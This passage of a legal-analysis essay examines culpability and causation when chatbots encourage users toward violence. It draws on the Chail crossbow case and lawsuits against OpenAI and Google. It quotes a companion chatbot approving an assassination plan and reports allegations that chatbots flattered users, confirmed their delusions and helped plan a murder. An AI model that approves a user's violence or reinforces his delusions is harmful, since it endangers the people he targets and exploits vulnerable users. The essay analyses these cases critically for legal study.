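# Culpability when a chatbot encourages a user toward violence

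## What does it mean for a chatbot to encourage violence, and who could be blamed?

A chatbot encourages violence when its replies approve of harming someone, urge the user on, or reassure a user who has doubts. Today's chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to reply to what a person types. They answer at any hour, for as long as the user likes, and they tend to agree with the user. Usually this does little harm. But some users who spoke of killing received approval, or confirmation of the fears behind the idea, and then attacked people or tried to. An early example was an English man who told a chatbot companion that he would kill the Queen. Victims' families and at least ten US states have since sued providers, the companies that build or run the chatbots and set how they behave.

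The hard cases involve a user who already wanted to commit violence, had planned it or had firmly decided on it before the chatbot encouraged him. If he would have done it anyway, it is unclear what the encouragement added. It is also unclear how culpable each party is, meaning how much blame it deserves given what it did, knew and intended.

In an invented case, a man tells a chatbot that his former business partner cheated him out of his savings and that nobody will do anything about it. He writes that he has thought it over and is going to the partner's house on Friday to kill him. The chatbot replies that his anger makes complete sense after what he has been through, and that it takes strength to stop waiting for other people to put things right. On Friday he goes to the house and kills the partner.

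### Four kinds of conduct

The model's reply consists only of approving words. It gives the man no information or means that he lacked. If the reply had any effect, it was through his state of mind, perhaps by easing a doubt, and that is hard to prove afterwards.

Suppose he had also asked where the partner now lives, and the model had found the address. That would be practical help even if every line of its reply had expressed disapproval of him. Help tends to leave better evidence than approval does, since investigators can check whether he already had the address and whether he used it.

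In another version, the model ignores the threat and drafts the bank letter he asked for. It has not approved of violence or helped with it, but it also has not tried to dissuade him, whereas a decent friend would have objected and tried to get him to talk to someone. Courts are generally slower to hold people responsible for failing to act than for acting, and they first need a reason why this party had a duty to step in.

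In another case, the model objects firmly, the provider's software flags the message, and an employee reads it, but nobody calls the police. That failure lies with the company's staff and procedures, and it would be the same whatever the model had replied.

Real complaints tend to combine different kinds of conduct. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on October 14, 2026 against OpenAI, the provider of ChatGPT. The harms they allege include "promoting, assisting with, or failing to discourage violence and suicide", which covers three kinds of conduct. Survivors of the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege both that OpenAI gave the shooter "substantial assistance and encouragement" and that it failed to alert the police, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over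 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026).

Evidence for one of these allegations may not support the others. Dupré recounts *Wall Street Journal* reporting that OpenAI considered warning local police months before the shooting, but decided against it and deactivated the shooter's account, and that the shooter then opened another. This bears directly on the allegation that OpenAI failed to alert police, but it leaves open whether ChatGPT ever approved of an attack and whether any approval made a difference.

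### Who might be at fault

The user is the most obvious person to blame. In the hypothetical case, he chose to kill, announced his plan days ahead and carried it out. Encouragement rarely removes that blame, though youth or serious mental illness can reduce it.

If a person had written the model's reply, their fault would be that they approved of a killing when they should have objected. Philosophers disagree about whether a program can deserve blame at all. For now, a model has no legal standing of its own, so nobody can prosecute it or collect damages from it.

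The provider could be blamed for what it did before and after the conversation, though it did not write the chatbot's messages itself. It may have trained the model in a way that made it too agreeable, released it without enough testing, told the public that it was safe, or left out safeguards that would have steered the conversation toward help. Afterwards, it may have failed to act on a warning. Bernard and Hendrix find most of these accusations in the state suits. The attorneys general allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety and rushed out successive models with too little safety testing. They also cite sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or safety, as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users and make them dependent. These are all allegations, and many concern the company's general conduct, which a family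 suing over one killing would still have to connect to a particular conversation.

Blaming one party for violence does not require blaming another less. Two people who plan a murder together can each be fully culpable for it, and finding a provider reckless would not make the killer less culpable. Civil courts often divide damages by percentage to decide how much each party pays, which can give the impression that whatever blame one party bears, another escapes.

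### Crimes, civil claims and causes

A criminal charge is the state's accusation that someone broke a law that carries punishment, and a prosecutor must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil claim, one party asks a court to order another to pay compensation or change its conduct. That party usually has to show only that its account is more likely true than not, a standard called "preponderance of the evidence" in US law. The injured person or their family normally brings the claim, but a state can too, as the attorneys general did. A provider could therefore owe a family millions over a conversation that would not lead to a criminal conviction.

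Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and has also brought the first state-led lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman (Rinkerman, 2026).

Plaintiffs can also use criminal law to support a civil claim. Reason's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* covers an early group of suits against OpenAI in California. In four of them, the plaintiffs rely on the state's criminal ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and in one of the four they also invoke its manslaughter law. They argue that breaking such a law is enough to show that a company was careless, a doctrine lawyers call negligence per se. A murder victim's relatives would have to find another law that fits, because the ban on aiding or encouraging suicide doesn't cover murder.

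In either kind of case, causing harm and being culpable for it are separate matters. A careful driver who hits a child running out from between parked cars has caused an injury but deserves no blame. A man who urges his friend to commit a murder deserves blame even if the friend ignores him. Similarly, a chatbot's approval might push a user into violence in a way that no provider could have foreseen, or a grossly careless provider might release a model whose approval makes no difference to a user who has already decided to act.

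Five terms do most of the work in these arguments.

Something is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Some courts ask instead whether it was a substantial factor in the harm. Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* cites the California case *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991) for this test.

A legal cause, also called a proximate cause, is a factual cause close enough to the harm for the law to hold someone responsible. For example, a killer's birth is a factual cause of the killing, but no court would hold his parents liable merely for having him.

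An intervening act is a later free choice by another person that may break the legal link between the first act and the harm. In the invented case, it is the man's own decision to go to the house on Friday. A court would ask how free that decision was and whether the provider should have foreseen it.

A guilty mind, or *mens rea*, is the mental state that a crime requires, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. Someone who says "good for you" without realizing that his friend is talking about murder does not intend a murder, even if the friend goes on to commit one.

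A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a given person or class of people. The murdered partner may never have used the chatbot, in which case his family would have to show that the provider owed this duty to a stranger.

Ayanian expects the negligence and wrongful death claims against providers to be decided on causation and to depend heavily on the facts of each case. That forecast is based on three suits, which concern two suicides and one man who killed his mother and then himself. It seems right for all three, but the killing of the mother raises a further difficulty. Unlike the users who died by suicide, she was not the person the chatbot was addressing, and the provider's lawyers can be expected to point to her son's choice to kill her.

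Strict product liability makes a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defective product, even if nobody was careless. Plaintiffs would not have to prove fault, but they would still have to prove causation. Ayanian doubts that courts will extend the rule to language models, because courts have typically treated software as a service rather than a product. OpenAI makes the same argument in its court filings, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), while the families answer that the company's design choices are product defects.

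### What the user already wanted

"Already inclined" covers people in very different states, and the case against the model and the provider changes with them.

Some users have only a wish, such as a man who writes that he would like his former partner dead but hasn't decided to do anything about it. People often say such things in anger and never act on them. If this man does act after weeks of approval from the chatbot, there is a fair argument that the approval turned a fantasy into an intention, because he still had so much left to decide. But neither the model nor the provider had much reason to treat him as dangerous.

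The reverse is true when the user already has a plan. The man in the invented case had chosen a target and a day before the model replied, so it is much harder to claim that the partner would be alive but for the reply. It is perhaps not impossible, since people with plans still hesitate and sometimes call them off. But the provider cannot so easily claim that it had no notice. As a user's plan becomes more settled, the argument that approving words caused the harm gets weaker, while the argument that someone should have tried to dissuade him or raised the alarm gets stronger.

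When a user's purpose rests on a delusion, a chatbot can encourage violence without approving of it or even mentioning it. Suppose that a man believes his partner is poisoning his water, and the chatbot agrees that the water sounds suspicious. Confirming his false belief can encourage him to attack his partner, because he may see the attack as self-defense. Several complaints follow this pattern. The plaintiffs' law firm Edelson (2026) describes its suit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, whose father alleges that Google's Gemini built up a delusional world that led Gavalas to attempt a mass-casualty attack near Miami's airport before he took his own life. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* covers a case alleging that ChatGPT fueled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a plan to help her murder him, which would be both encouragement and practical help.

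Delusion also affects the user's share of the blame, because a person who has lost touch with reality may not be fully culpable for what he does. His act is less clearly a free choice, so the provider has a weaker argument that it was an intervening act.

Whether a user seems already inclined toward violence also depends on which part of the conversation one examines. A user may have only a grudge in January but, after talking to the same chatbot throughout, have a date and a target by March. Anyone who reads only the last evening's messages will see a man who had already decided. If the Gavalas allegations are true, he was not inclined toward violence when the conversation began, and the conversation produced that purpose.

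### The scale of the litigation

The latest overall count, from Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), is around 80 tort suits (claims for civil wrongs) and state attorney general suits against OpenAI in the United States as of October 15, 2026. The figure is unofficial, leaves out other providers and does not separate the suits by type of harm. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Tort Lawsuit Tracker* (2026) credits the tracker of such cases to Ed Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University. By December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal, 33 suits against OpenAI were part of a single coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, which the Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* describes as arising from one OpenAI model, GPT-4o. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes the litigation there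 as being about self-harm and suicide. Most of the separate incidents that have led to lawsuits do seem to involve suicide, while a smaller group involves violence against others. Violence against others makes up a larger share when suits are counted instead of incidents. When Dupré reported more than 50 harm suits against OpenAI in early September, 37 of them came from Tumbler Ridge, where one attacker killed eight people and wounded 27.

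## What did the court decide about the man who told a chatbot he would kill the Queen?

On Christmas morning in 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, in a private part of the grounds of Windsor Castle. He was wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow, and he told the officer who stopped him that he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to Sarai, a chatbot companion he had created on the Replika app, and had told it what he meant to do. In October 2023, a judge at the Central Criminal Court in London sentenced him to nine years.

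Chail had pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the sovereign, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill, so there was no trial. The main dispute was about his state of mind, since serious mental disorder can reduce an offender's culpability and so the sentence. LBC's *Teen who plotted to kill Queen with crossbow at Windsor Castle* (2023) quotes the prosecutor, Alison Morgan, as saying that the "heart of the issue" was whether hallucinations had taken away his self-control. The judge, Mr Justice Hilliard, heard psychiatric evidence over six days. In *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), he refers to the chatbot often, mostly as evidence of how ill Chail was.

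### The plan came before the chatbot

Chail told a psychiatrist that a family trip to Amritsar in 2018 had left him angry about the 1919 massacre there, when British troops fired on a crowd. In early 2021 he formed a plan to assassinate the Queen, mainly as revenge but also to give his life a purpose. That spring he applied to several of the armed forces and to the Ministry of Defence Police, and he later accepted that some of these applications were attempts to get close to the royal family. None succeeded. In September he searched the internet for "Sandringham Christmas" (Sandringham is another royal residence), and on November 9 he bought the crossbow.

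He joined Replika on December 2, more than three weeks after that purchase. He told his chatbot, Sarai, on December 5 that he was an assassin, and on December 17 that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. He had been planning for most of a year and already owned the weapon before the chatbot could have encouraged him.

In a long journal that he tried to email to his sister a few hours before the arrest, he claimed to have been planning the attack since he was a schoolboy, and he told her that little could have stopped him. Those claims would nearly settle whether the chatbot made a difference if they were reliable, but he also wrote in the journal that he would remove the parts where he was lying. One of the psychiatrists thought he may have altered it to make the attack look like revenge he had long intended. The dates of the crossbow purchase and the Replika account are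 better evidence because they don't depend on his word.

### What Sarai replied

The approving chatbot replies usually quoted from this case come from press reports of the prosecution's case and do not appear in the sentencing remarks. According to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*, the prosecution highlighted the messages in court and shared them with journalists.

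LBC printed the longest run of the exchanges. When Chail wrote that he was an assassin, Sarai replied that it was impressed and told him he was still a good person. When he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied "That's very wise" and added that he was very well trained. He asked whether he would be able to do it, and then whether he could even if she was at Windsor, and Sarai said yes both times. Lee (2023), reporting live from the sentencing for the BBC, described a further exchange in which Chail asked whether he had to try and Sarai replied "you have to".

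Morgan told the court that Sarai appeared to "bolster" Chail's resolve and "support him", according to Duncan's *AI chat bot 'encouraged' Star Wars fan's plot to kill queen* (2023). That seems a fair description of these exchanges, but they are a prosecutor's selection from a much larger log. Chail and Sarai exchanged 5,280 messages, many of them sexually explicit, according to the Guardian report preserved in the AI Incident Database as *AI chatbot ‘encouraged’ man who planned to kill queen, court told* (2023).

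Hilliard's own extracts are more mixed. On December 11, Sarai asked what would happen once Chail had achieved his purpose. He said he would probably die, and Sarai replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. Two days later he asked whether it thought he was mad, delusional or insecure, and it said no. On December 22 he asked for advice about going after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him that this would be all right. On Christmas Eve he told it he would die the next day. It answered that it would never let that happen, but also agreed that they would be united in death.

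The chatbot's reply about living seems to have influenced Chail. Two months after his arrest, he told police that he had been hiding in what he saw as the perfect position when he remembered being told that his purpose was to live. He said he then realized he was not a killer, came out and walked up to the officer. The judge accepted this account, writing that Chail remembered what Sarai had said "and so he abandoned his plan". This was the only point in his conclusions where the judge found that particular words from the chatbot had changed what Chail did.

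There are reasons not to rely on this too heavily. Chail told the story while he was a patient in a secure hospital and under criminal investigation, and he never gave evidence in court. Hilliard mentioned it when discussing whether Chail had lost touch with reality, and in that context, abandoning an assassination because he remembered a chatbot's remark makes him look unwell. On December 11, Sarai objected to Chail's own death but not to the killing, and six days later it called his purpose wise.

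### What the psychiatrists disagreed about

Three psychiatrists gave evidence, and they agreed on little beyond the fact that Chail had been lonely and depressed.

The defense had instructed Dr Hafferty, who was in charge of Chail's care at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, for most of 2022. He thought that Chail had autism and had become psychotic before the offense, and that the psychosis and depression had "critically impaired" his judgment and his control over his actions. He also doubted that Chail would have tried to kill the Queen. According to The Independent's *Teen who threatened to kill late Queen with crossbow*, Hafferty told the court that Chail had expected guards to kill him first and was surprised to get so far.

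Dr Brown, who took over Chail's care in November 2022, also diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and saw evidence of autism. He was more cautious about the effects of the illness. He thought it had arguably impaired Chail's ability to make rational choices to some extent, but that the planning showed Chail had not lost that ability.

Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, found neither psychosis nor autism in Chail. He saw him as a naive, isolated 19-year-old who was angry about his life and wanted a purpose and some notoriety. Chail had described four figures who kept him company, three men and a woman. Blackwood thought Chail had imagined them, could summon them at will and knew they were not real. Nothing in Blackwood's account reduced Chail's culpability.

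Blackwood and Hafferty also read the chat log differently. On December 18, Chail suggested to Sarai that it loved him only because of its programming, and it replied that it was a robot "through and through". The next day it told him that their love was real. In his report, Blackwood treated Chail's doubts as a sign that he knew he was talking to software, although in court Blackwood called himself "neutral" on this, according to BBC's *Windsor crossbow intruder sent sex texts to chatbot*. Hafferty argued that Chail had tested whether Sarai was real but had not accepted the answer, because he still believed that they would be together after death.

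Brown and Blackwood held similar views on the chatbot's encouragement. Brown thought that Chail, being lonely, depressed and suicidal, "would have been particularly vulnerable" to the encouragement it appeared to have given him. Blackwood thought that its supportive programming "may have served to bolster and reinforce the defendant's intentions". Their agreement carries some weight because they disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic at all, and Blackwood was the expert for the side that wanted him held fully responsible. But both chose cautious words, and Blackwood's "reinforce" implies that Chail already had the intention. Neither expert is recorded as thinking that Chail would have stayed at home without Sarai.

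Chail told Brown that he had experienced the four figures, whom he thought of as angels, since primary school, and that he believed Sarai on Replika was one of them. He said they had encouraged him but had never told him to assassinate the Queen. If that is right, the app was only the latest place he found approval, and without it he might still have had the other figures. But he also told Brown that being united with Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motivating factor.

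### Why the judge held him responsible

Hilliard accepted parts of each side's case. He found that Chail was psychotic by December 25, had mild to moderate depression, and was probably autistic. He accepted Hafferty's point about the failed tests of reality, and he described Chail's belief that he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot as delusional. He thought that by Christmas Chail had also developed a delusion that his life's purpose was to avenge injustice.

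Hilliard nevertheless concluded that Chail's responsibility was "still significant", chiefly because Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before he became psychotic. The idea, Hilliard wrote, "was not itself a product of mental illness". He could not say when the psychosis began, but he put it no earlier than September 2021. That spring, when Chail was applying to the armed forces to get nearer his target, he was working, living at home and giving no cause for concern. The psychosis then centred on things that already preoccupied him. Even after September, he made his purchases and preparations in an organized way and hid what they were for.

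The same dates count against the idea having come from Sarai, though Hilliard did not draw that conclusion himself, presumably because he did not need to. They are weaker evidence about why Chail carried on. A man can form an intention while well and act on it only because illness later weakens his restraint. Hilliard allowed for this by reducing the sentence for mental disorder. Encouragement could in principle have a similar effect by sustaining a plan that would otherwise have faded, and the order of events does not rule that out.

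### What he deducted, and for what

The defense accepted that Chail had intended to kill the Queen, which made his Treason Act offense the most serious of its kind. Hilliard started at or near the top of the sentencing range for each offense, then reduced the sentence in stages. The figures below are in months.

| Offense | Legal maximum | After age, remorse and clean record | After mental disorder | After guilty plea | Final sentence |
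|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempting to injure or alarm the sovereign | 84 | 80 | 66 | 44 | 44 |
| Having an offensive weapon | 48 | 42 | 35 | 23 | 16 |
| Making threats to kill | 120 | 96 | 80 | 53 | 48 |

The last column includes a reduction for totality, the principle in English law that consecutive sentences should not add up to more than the conduct as a whole deserves. The three sentences total 108 months, or nine years, with a further five years on licence, meaning supervised release under conditions.

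Hilliard decided that a hospital order alone would not be suitable, so he combined the prison sentence with a hospital direction. Chail would stay at Broadmoor until he had received the treatment he needed, then move to prison if any of his custodial term remained. Time in hospital counts toward the sentence.

The court took 14, 7 and 16 months off the three figures for mental disorder, about a sixth in each case. It made no deduction at any stage for the chatbot's encouragement.

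The chatbot may have affected the sentence indirectly. Chail's belief that he could reach a being called Sarai through the app was one of the signs that persuaded Hilliard that Chail was psychotic, and Hilliard reduced the sentence because of the psychosis. The same reasoning would have applied if Chail had held this delusion about a chatbot that never approved of anything. Hilliard also did not list Chail's decision to give up the plan as a separate ground for leniency, so neither Sarai's approval nor its remark about living counted separately in the sentence.

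### Did the judge find that the chatbot was part of the reason?

Later writers have often said so. Krook (2026) writes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that the judge found the chatbot's encouraging words to be "part of the reason Chail committed the crime", and cites the sentencing remarks without giving a paragraph number.

The passages that could support this are in the summaries of the expert evidence. Paragraph 57 contains Brown's view that Chail was vulnerable to encouragement, and paragraph 68 contains Blackwood's view that the chatbot may have reinforced his intentions. Hilliard gave his own conclusions on responsibility in paragraphs 87 to 101. He began by asking what had prompted Chail to behave as he did, then considered Chail's own explanation, that he was avenging injustices such as the massacre. He did not mention the chatbot's approval of the plan in those paragraphs.

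Two experts thought the chatbot's encouragement may have had some effect on Chail, but Hilliard, the judge, did not decide whether it had. AIPressRoom's *A Chatbot Encouraged Him to Kill the Queen. It’s Just the Beginning*, a repost of a WIRED article, reports that Hilliard "concurred" with Brown about Chail's vulnerability to the chatbot. One could argue for that reading on the grounds that a judge who recites expert evidence without disagreeing has adopted it. But when Hilliard agreed with an expert on a disputed point, he tended to say so. He wrote that there was force in Hafferty's argument about the tests of reality, and that Brown was right to draw attention to how Chail had talked about a special purpose. He wrote nothing similar about vulnerability to the chatbot. His silence isn't a rejection, though, because he warned that he would not mention every point made in evidence.

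Krook's earlier paper, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), relies on a different paragraph, 97. Krook writes that conversations with the chatbot worsened Chail's mental health problems, and lists three factors that Hilliard mentioned in discussing culpability. Hilliard did give weight to three things in that paragraph: how Chail saw his purpose, his identification with a *Star Wars* villain of his own invention, and his belief that he could reach Sarai through a chatbot and would be reunited with it after death. All three describe his state of mind in the days before the arrest. The third concerns what he believed Sarai to be, and Hilliard did not find that the chatbot's replies had made him worse.

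Other accounts conflict with the fact that Chail began planning long before he had the app. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reported during the hearings that an artificial "girlfriend" had instigated the threat, which cannot be right if he conceived the plan in early 2021. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), which uses real incidents as models for simulated conversations, describes the chatbot as having strengthened his "progression from ideation to planning".

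It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that the chatbot may have influenced when Chail went, or even where. On December 22, Sarai reassured him about acting earlier than planned, and he booked his train to Windsor the same day. His journal also mentions that Sarai had said his target would be at a castle. But he had recorded a video announcing the assassination the day before he booked the train, and his searches in September already concerned Christmas. Hilliard noted these facts in his chronology but drew no conclusion from them about Sarai's influence.

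### What the case left undecided

Chail was the only defendant. The charges against him, listed in the Crown Prosecution Service's statement *Windsor Castle intruder pleads guilty to threatening to kill Her late Majesty*, did not require the court to decide whether anyone had encouraged him or whether he would have gone to Windsor without encouragement. Hilliard also did not have to consider whether a person would have committed a crime by typing Sarai's replies.

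Replika's maker was not on trial. The sentencing remarks contain no findings about how the company designed or tested the app, whether anyone there knew of the messages, or what a careful company would have done about them. Krook acknowledges that the judge did not address the company's liability. Nobody was hurt, so there was also no injury of the kind behind most civil claims. A court hearing such a claim against a provider would need its own evidence on these points, and a Crown Court judge's sentencing remarks would not bind it.

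## Can words be the cause when the listener was already inclined to act?

Unlike the judge who sentenced Chail, a court hearing a civil claim over an attack would have to decide whether a chatbot's encouragement contributed to it. The victim's family would need to prove that the encouragement was both a factual and a legal cause of the harm.

### Would he have done it anyway?

The usual legal test of factual cause is the "but for" test. Under *Motor Vehicle Homicide* (2023), a Massachusetts model jury instruction, a driver is not responsible for a death that would have occurred without his acts.

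In the invented case of the man who kills his former business partner, the victim's family would have to show that the partner would probably have lived if the chatbot had replied differently. The provider would answer that the killer had already decided whom to attack and on what day.

In a negligence claim, the court considers what would have happened if the defendant had taken reasonable care. A careful provider's chatbot would presumably have objected to the killing and steered the man toward help, so the family can compare the chatbot's approval with dissuasion instead of with silence. This helps their case, but they then have to show that dissuasion would probably have worked on a man who had already made up his mind.

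### The arithmetic of a prior inclination

Some invented numbers show how much the starting point matters. Suppose 1,000 users are in this man's position and 10% of them would attack someone without encouragement, but 15% would if a chatbot encouraged them all. Assume also that encouragement never deters anyone, so everyone who would have attacked without it still does.

There are now 150 attacks. Of these, 100 would have happened anyway, and 50, or a third, happened only because of the encouragement. If the attack rate had risen from 10% to 25%, there would be 250 attacks, and 150 of them, or 60%, would have happened only because of the encouragement.

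| Chance of attack without encouragement | Chance with encouragement | Attacks per 1,000 encouraged users | Attacks that would not otherwise have happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 10% | 25% | 250 | 150 | 60% |
| 50% | 100% | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 60% | 90% | 900 | 300 | 33% |
| 60% | 100% | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |

The share of the risk due to encouragement is the rise in the chance of an attack divided by the final chance. This share exceeds one half only if encouragement more than doubles the chance of an attack. If the starting chance is above 50%, it can't double, so the share stays below half however persuasive the chatbot was.

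A civil plaintiff has to show that causation is more likely than not, meaning that its probability is above one half. A US federal appeals court applied this standard in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a case about birth defects that families blamed on a pregnancy drug. Under California law, it required the families to show that the drug had more than doubled the risk. In *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), a California appeal court similarly ruled out wrongful death claims where the patient would not have had a better than even chance of survival with proper medical treatment.

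When courts have only these figures to go on, the results can look unfair to both families and defendants. If encouragement raises the chance of violence from 10% to 15%, all 150 families lose their cases, including the 50 whose relatives would be alive without it. If it raises the chance from 10% to 25%, all 250 families win, including 100 whose relatives would have died anyway.

Dropping the assumption that encouragement deters no one helps the families' case, because it makes the one-third figure a minimum. Some users might be alarmed to find a machine approving of their plan and give it up. If 20 of the original 100 attackers did this and the total was still 150, 70 of the attacks would be due to the encouragement. Comparing approval with dissuasion also helps the families. If a firm objection would have lowered the chance of an attack to 6%, it would have prevented 90 of the 150 attacks,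 or 60%.

The stretch of conversation that a court examines can matter even more. Suppose a user has a 5% chance of attacking someone in January. After two months of approving replies the chance is 60%, and after one more reply on the last evening it is 70%. If the chatbot was responsible for the whole rise, the last reply made the difference in about 14% of such attacks, and the conversation as a whole did so in about 93%. A provider will therefore want the court to focus on the last evening, while a family will want it to consider everything since January.

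Nobody has measured these chances for any chatbot. Even if someone had, a court would be deciding about one man, and evidence about him could easily outweigh an average. The family's case would be far stronger than the averages suggest if he wrote on Thursday that he couldn't go through with it and set off only after the chatbot told him he could. It would be weaker if he had bought a weapon before he first opened the app, as Chail had.

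### California's substantial factor test

The California courts hearing the coordinated suits against OpenAI use different wording. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales*, which Ayanian cites for its test of causation in negligence, a 12-year-old boy drowned at a lake while in the care of a friend's parents. The jury found the friend's parents negligent but decided that their negligence was not a "proximate cause" of his death. California's Supreme Court thought this phrase had probably misled the jurors. It held that trial judges should ask juries whether the negligence was a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.

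When the user was already inclined to act, a family suing in California has nearly the same difficulty proving causation as a family suing elsewhere. A factor can be substantial without being the main one, so a jury might well think that weeks of approval from a chatbot were a substantial factor in a killing even if the killer's grudge mattered more. But the court in *Mitchell* also said that the substantial factor test includes the "but for" test. California's standard jury instructions accordingly add, in most cases, that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

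The main exception to the but-for test is for two forces that would each have been enough alone. In the textbook example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either one would have destroyed. Each fire is a substantial factor, although the house would have burned without it. A family could argue that the user's own resolve and the chatbot's encouragement were like the two fires. The comparison is poor in most cases, because encouragement cannot kill anyone by itself. It works only through the user's resolve, and if that resolve was already sufficient, the encouragement seems to have added little.

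### This killing, on this day

The victim's family can better answer the claim that the man would have killed anyway by pointing out that courts ask what caused the death that actually occurred, when it occurred. Everyone dies eventually, so a killer is not excused because the victim would have died at some other time. Likewise, if the man would have lost his nerve on Friday without the chatbot's approval, that approval was a factual cause of Friday's killing, even if he might have tried again in the spring.

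A listener's high long-term risk of violence doesn't rule out encouragement as a cause of a particular attack. Suppose a man had a 60% chance of attacking his partner at some point, but only a 5% chance of doing so on a particular Friday. If encouragement raised the chance for that Friday to 20%, then in three quarters of such cases where he attacked that day, he would not have done so that day without it.

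The listener's existing inclination to act may still reduce the damages. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas* (1932), a boy lost his balance on a bridge in New Hampshire, grabbed a power company's wires and was electrocuted. The court held that if the fall would have killed or crippled him anyway, the company should pay only for the life he would otherwise have had. A provider could similarly argue that a partner already in danger from the user had a shorter life ahead of him, though a jury may find that argument distasteful.

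A family also cannot describe the event as precisely as it likes. If a chatbot's reply only delayed the man by the five minutes he spent reading it, he would have killed his partner five minutes earlier without it, but nobody would call the reply a meaningful cause of the death. The requirement that a factor be substantial lets a court disregard such trivial changes in timing.

Encouragement can also strengthen a man's intention to attack without changing when he attacks. It may keep him from turning back at the door, or from stopping when the victim pleads with him. The encouragement passes the "but for" test if he would otherwise have stopped, but not if it only made him feel better about something he would have done at the same moment and in the same way. Accomplice liability in criminal law can cover some encouragement even when it fails that test, because it does not require a "but for"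 cause.

### What the provider could foresee

Even a proven factual cause may be too remote from the harm to be a legal cause. Courts often decide this by asking what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen. The instruction in *Motor Vehicle Homicide* borrows its standard of causation from civil law. Under it, the prosecution must show that a reasonable person would have foreseen a risk of serious injury or death, and that the death was a natural and probable consequence of the driving. The prosecution does not have to show that the driver could have foreseen exactly how the injury came about.

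An attack is highly foreseeable if the user announced it in the chat. If he hid his plan and asked only for help with a short story, the provider can say that nothing suggested an attack. OpenAI has cited a user's earlier risk factors in its defense, but the more of those risks the user disclosed in the chat, the harder it is for a provider to claim that it could not have foreseen the outcome.

### When a free choice breaks the chain

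Foreseeing a crime has traditionally not been enough to make someone its legal cause. In the standard account, *Causation in the Law*, the philosopher H. L. A. Hart and the lawyer Tony Honoré wrote that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" act normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility if the second means to exploit the situation and is not acting in concert with the first. The hypothetical killer seems to fit this description well. He knew what he was doing, had thought it over and went to the house by himself.

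The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams applied the same idea to words. He accepted that urging someone to act may make them much more likely to do so, but denied that it causes the act the way a stove causes a kettle to boil. On this view, a prosecutor could prove that encouragement had raised the chance of an attack from 10% to 25% and still fail to show that the encouragement legally caused the attack.

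The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, endorsed both passages in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Simon Kennedy had prepared a dose of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction. Asked when a supplier is guilty of manslaughter if someone freely takes a drug and dies from it, they answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never." But they listed exceptions to the general assumption of free will for the young, the vulnerable and those not fully responsible for their actions, and for cases of duress, necessity, deception and mistake.

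A recent murder case tested how far the exception for deception goes. Benjamin Field pretended to love Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher, and persuaded him to change his will. Farquhar died in 2015 after drinking whisky and taking a sedative, and a jury convicted Field of murder in 2019. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 2021, reasoning that Farquhar's decision to drink was not properly informed because he did not know that Field wanted him dead. The court compared him to a weak swimmer who enters the water because a false friend has promised to rescue him.

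In *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026), a different panel of the Court of Appeal rejected that comparison. The swimmer goes in because of the promise, but there was no evidence that Farquhar drank because he expected Field to look after him. In December 2026 the UK Supreme Court unanimously agreed that the jury had been misdirected, according to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*. It held that *Kennedy* was still good law, and that a person's decision to drink is not uninformed merely because the supplier secretly hopes it will kill him. Field now faces a retrial, according to Hits Radio's *Benjamin Field to face retrial for murder of Peter Farquhar*.

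The Court of Appeal thought the case would have been straightforward if prosecutors had proved that Field secretly gave Farquhar the sedative, since Farquhar would then not have known how dangerous the whisky was. So a false belief can make a choice uninformed if it is about the act itself, but may not if it is about someone's motives. A user who thinks a chatbot admires him, when its provider has merely trained it to be agreeable, is wrong about why it praises him but still knows that he is going to kill a man.

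English courts have not always applied the principle so strictly. In *R v Wallace* (2018), the defendant threw acid over a man, leaving him paralyzed and in constant pain, and the man later chose euthanasia in Belgium. The trial judge held that this choice broke the chain of causation, but the Court of Appeal disagreed and sent the case back for a jury to decide. Critics have argued that the decision cannot be reconciled with *Kennedy*. Cherkassky compared *Kennedy* with two other English cases in which the defendant's unlawful act was minor, and also found that the courts had treated causation inconsistently.

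### Why complicity has rules of its own

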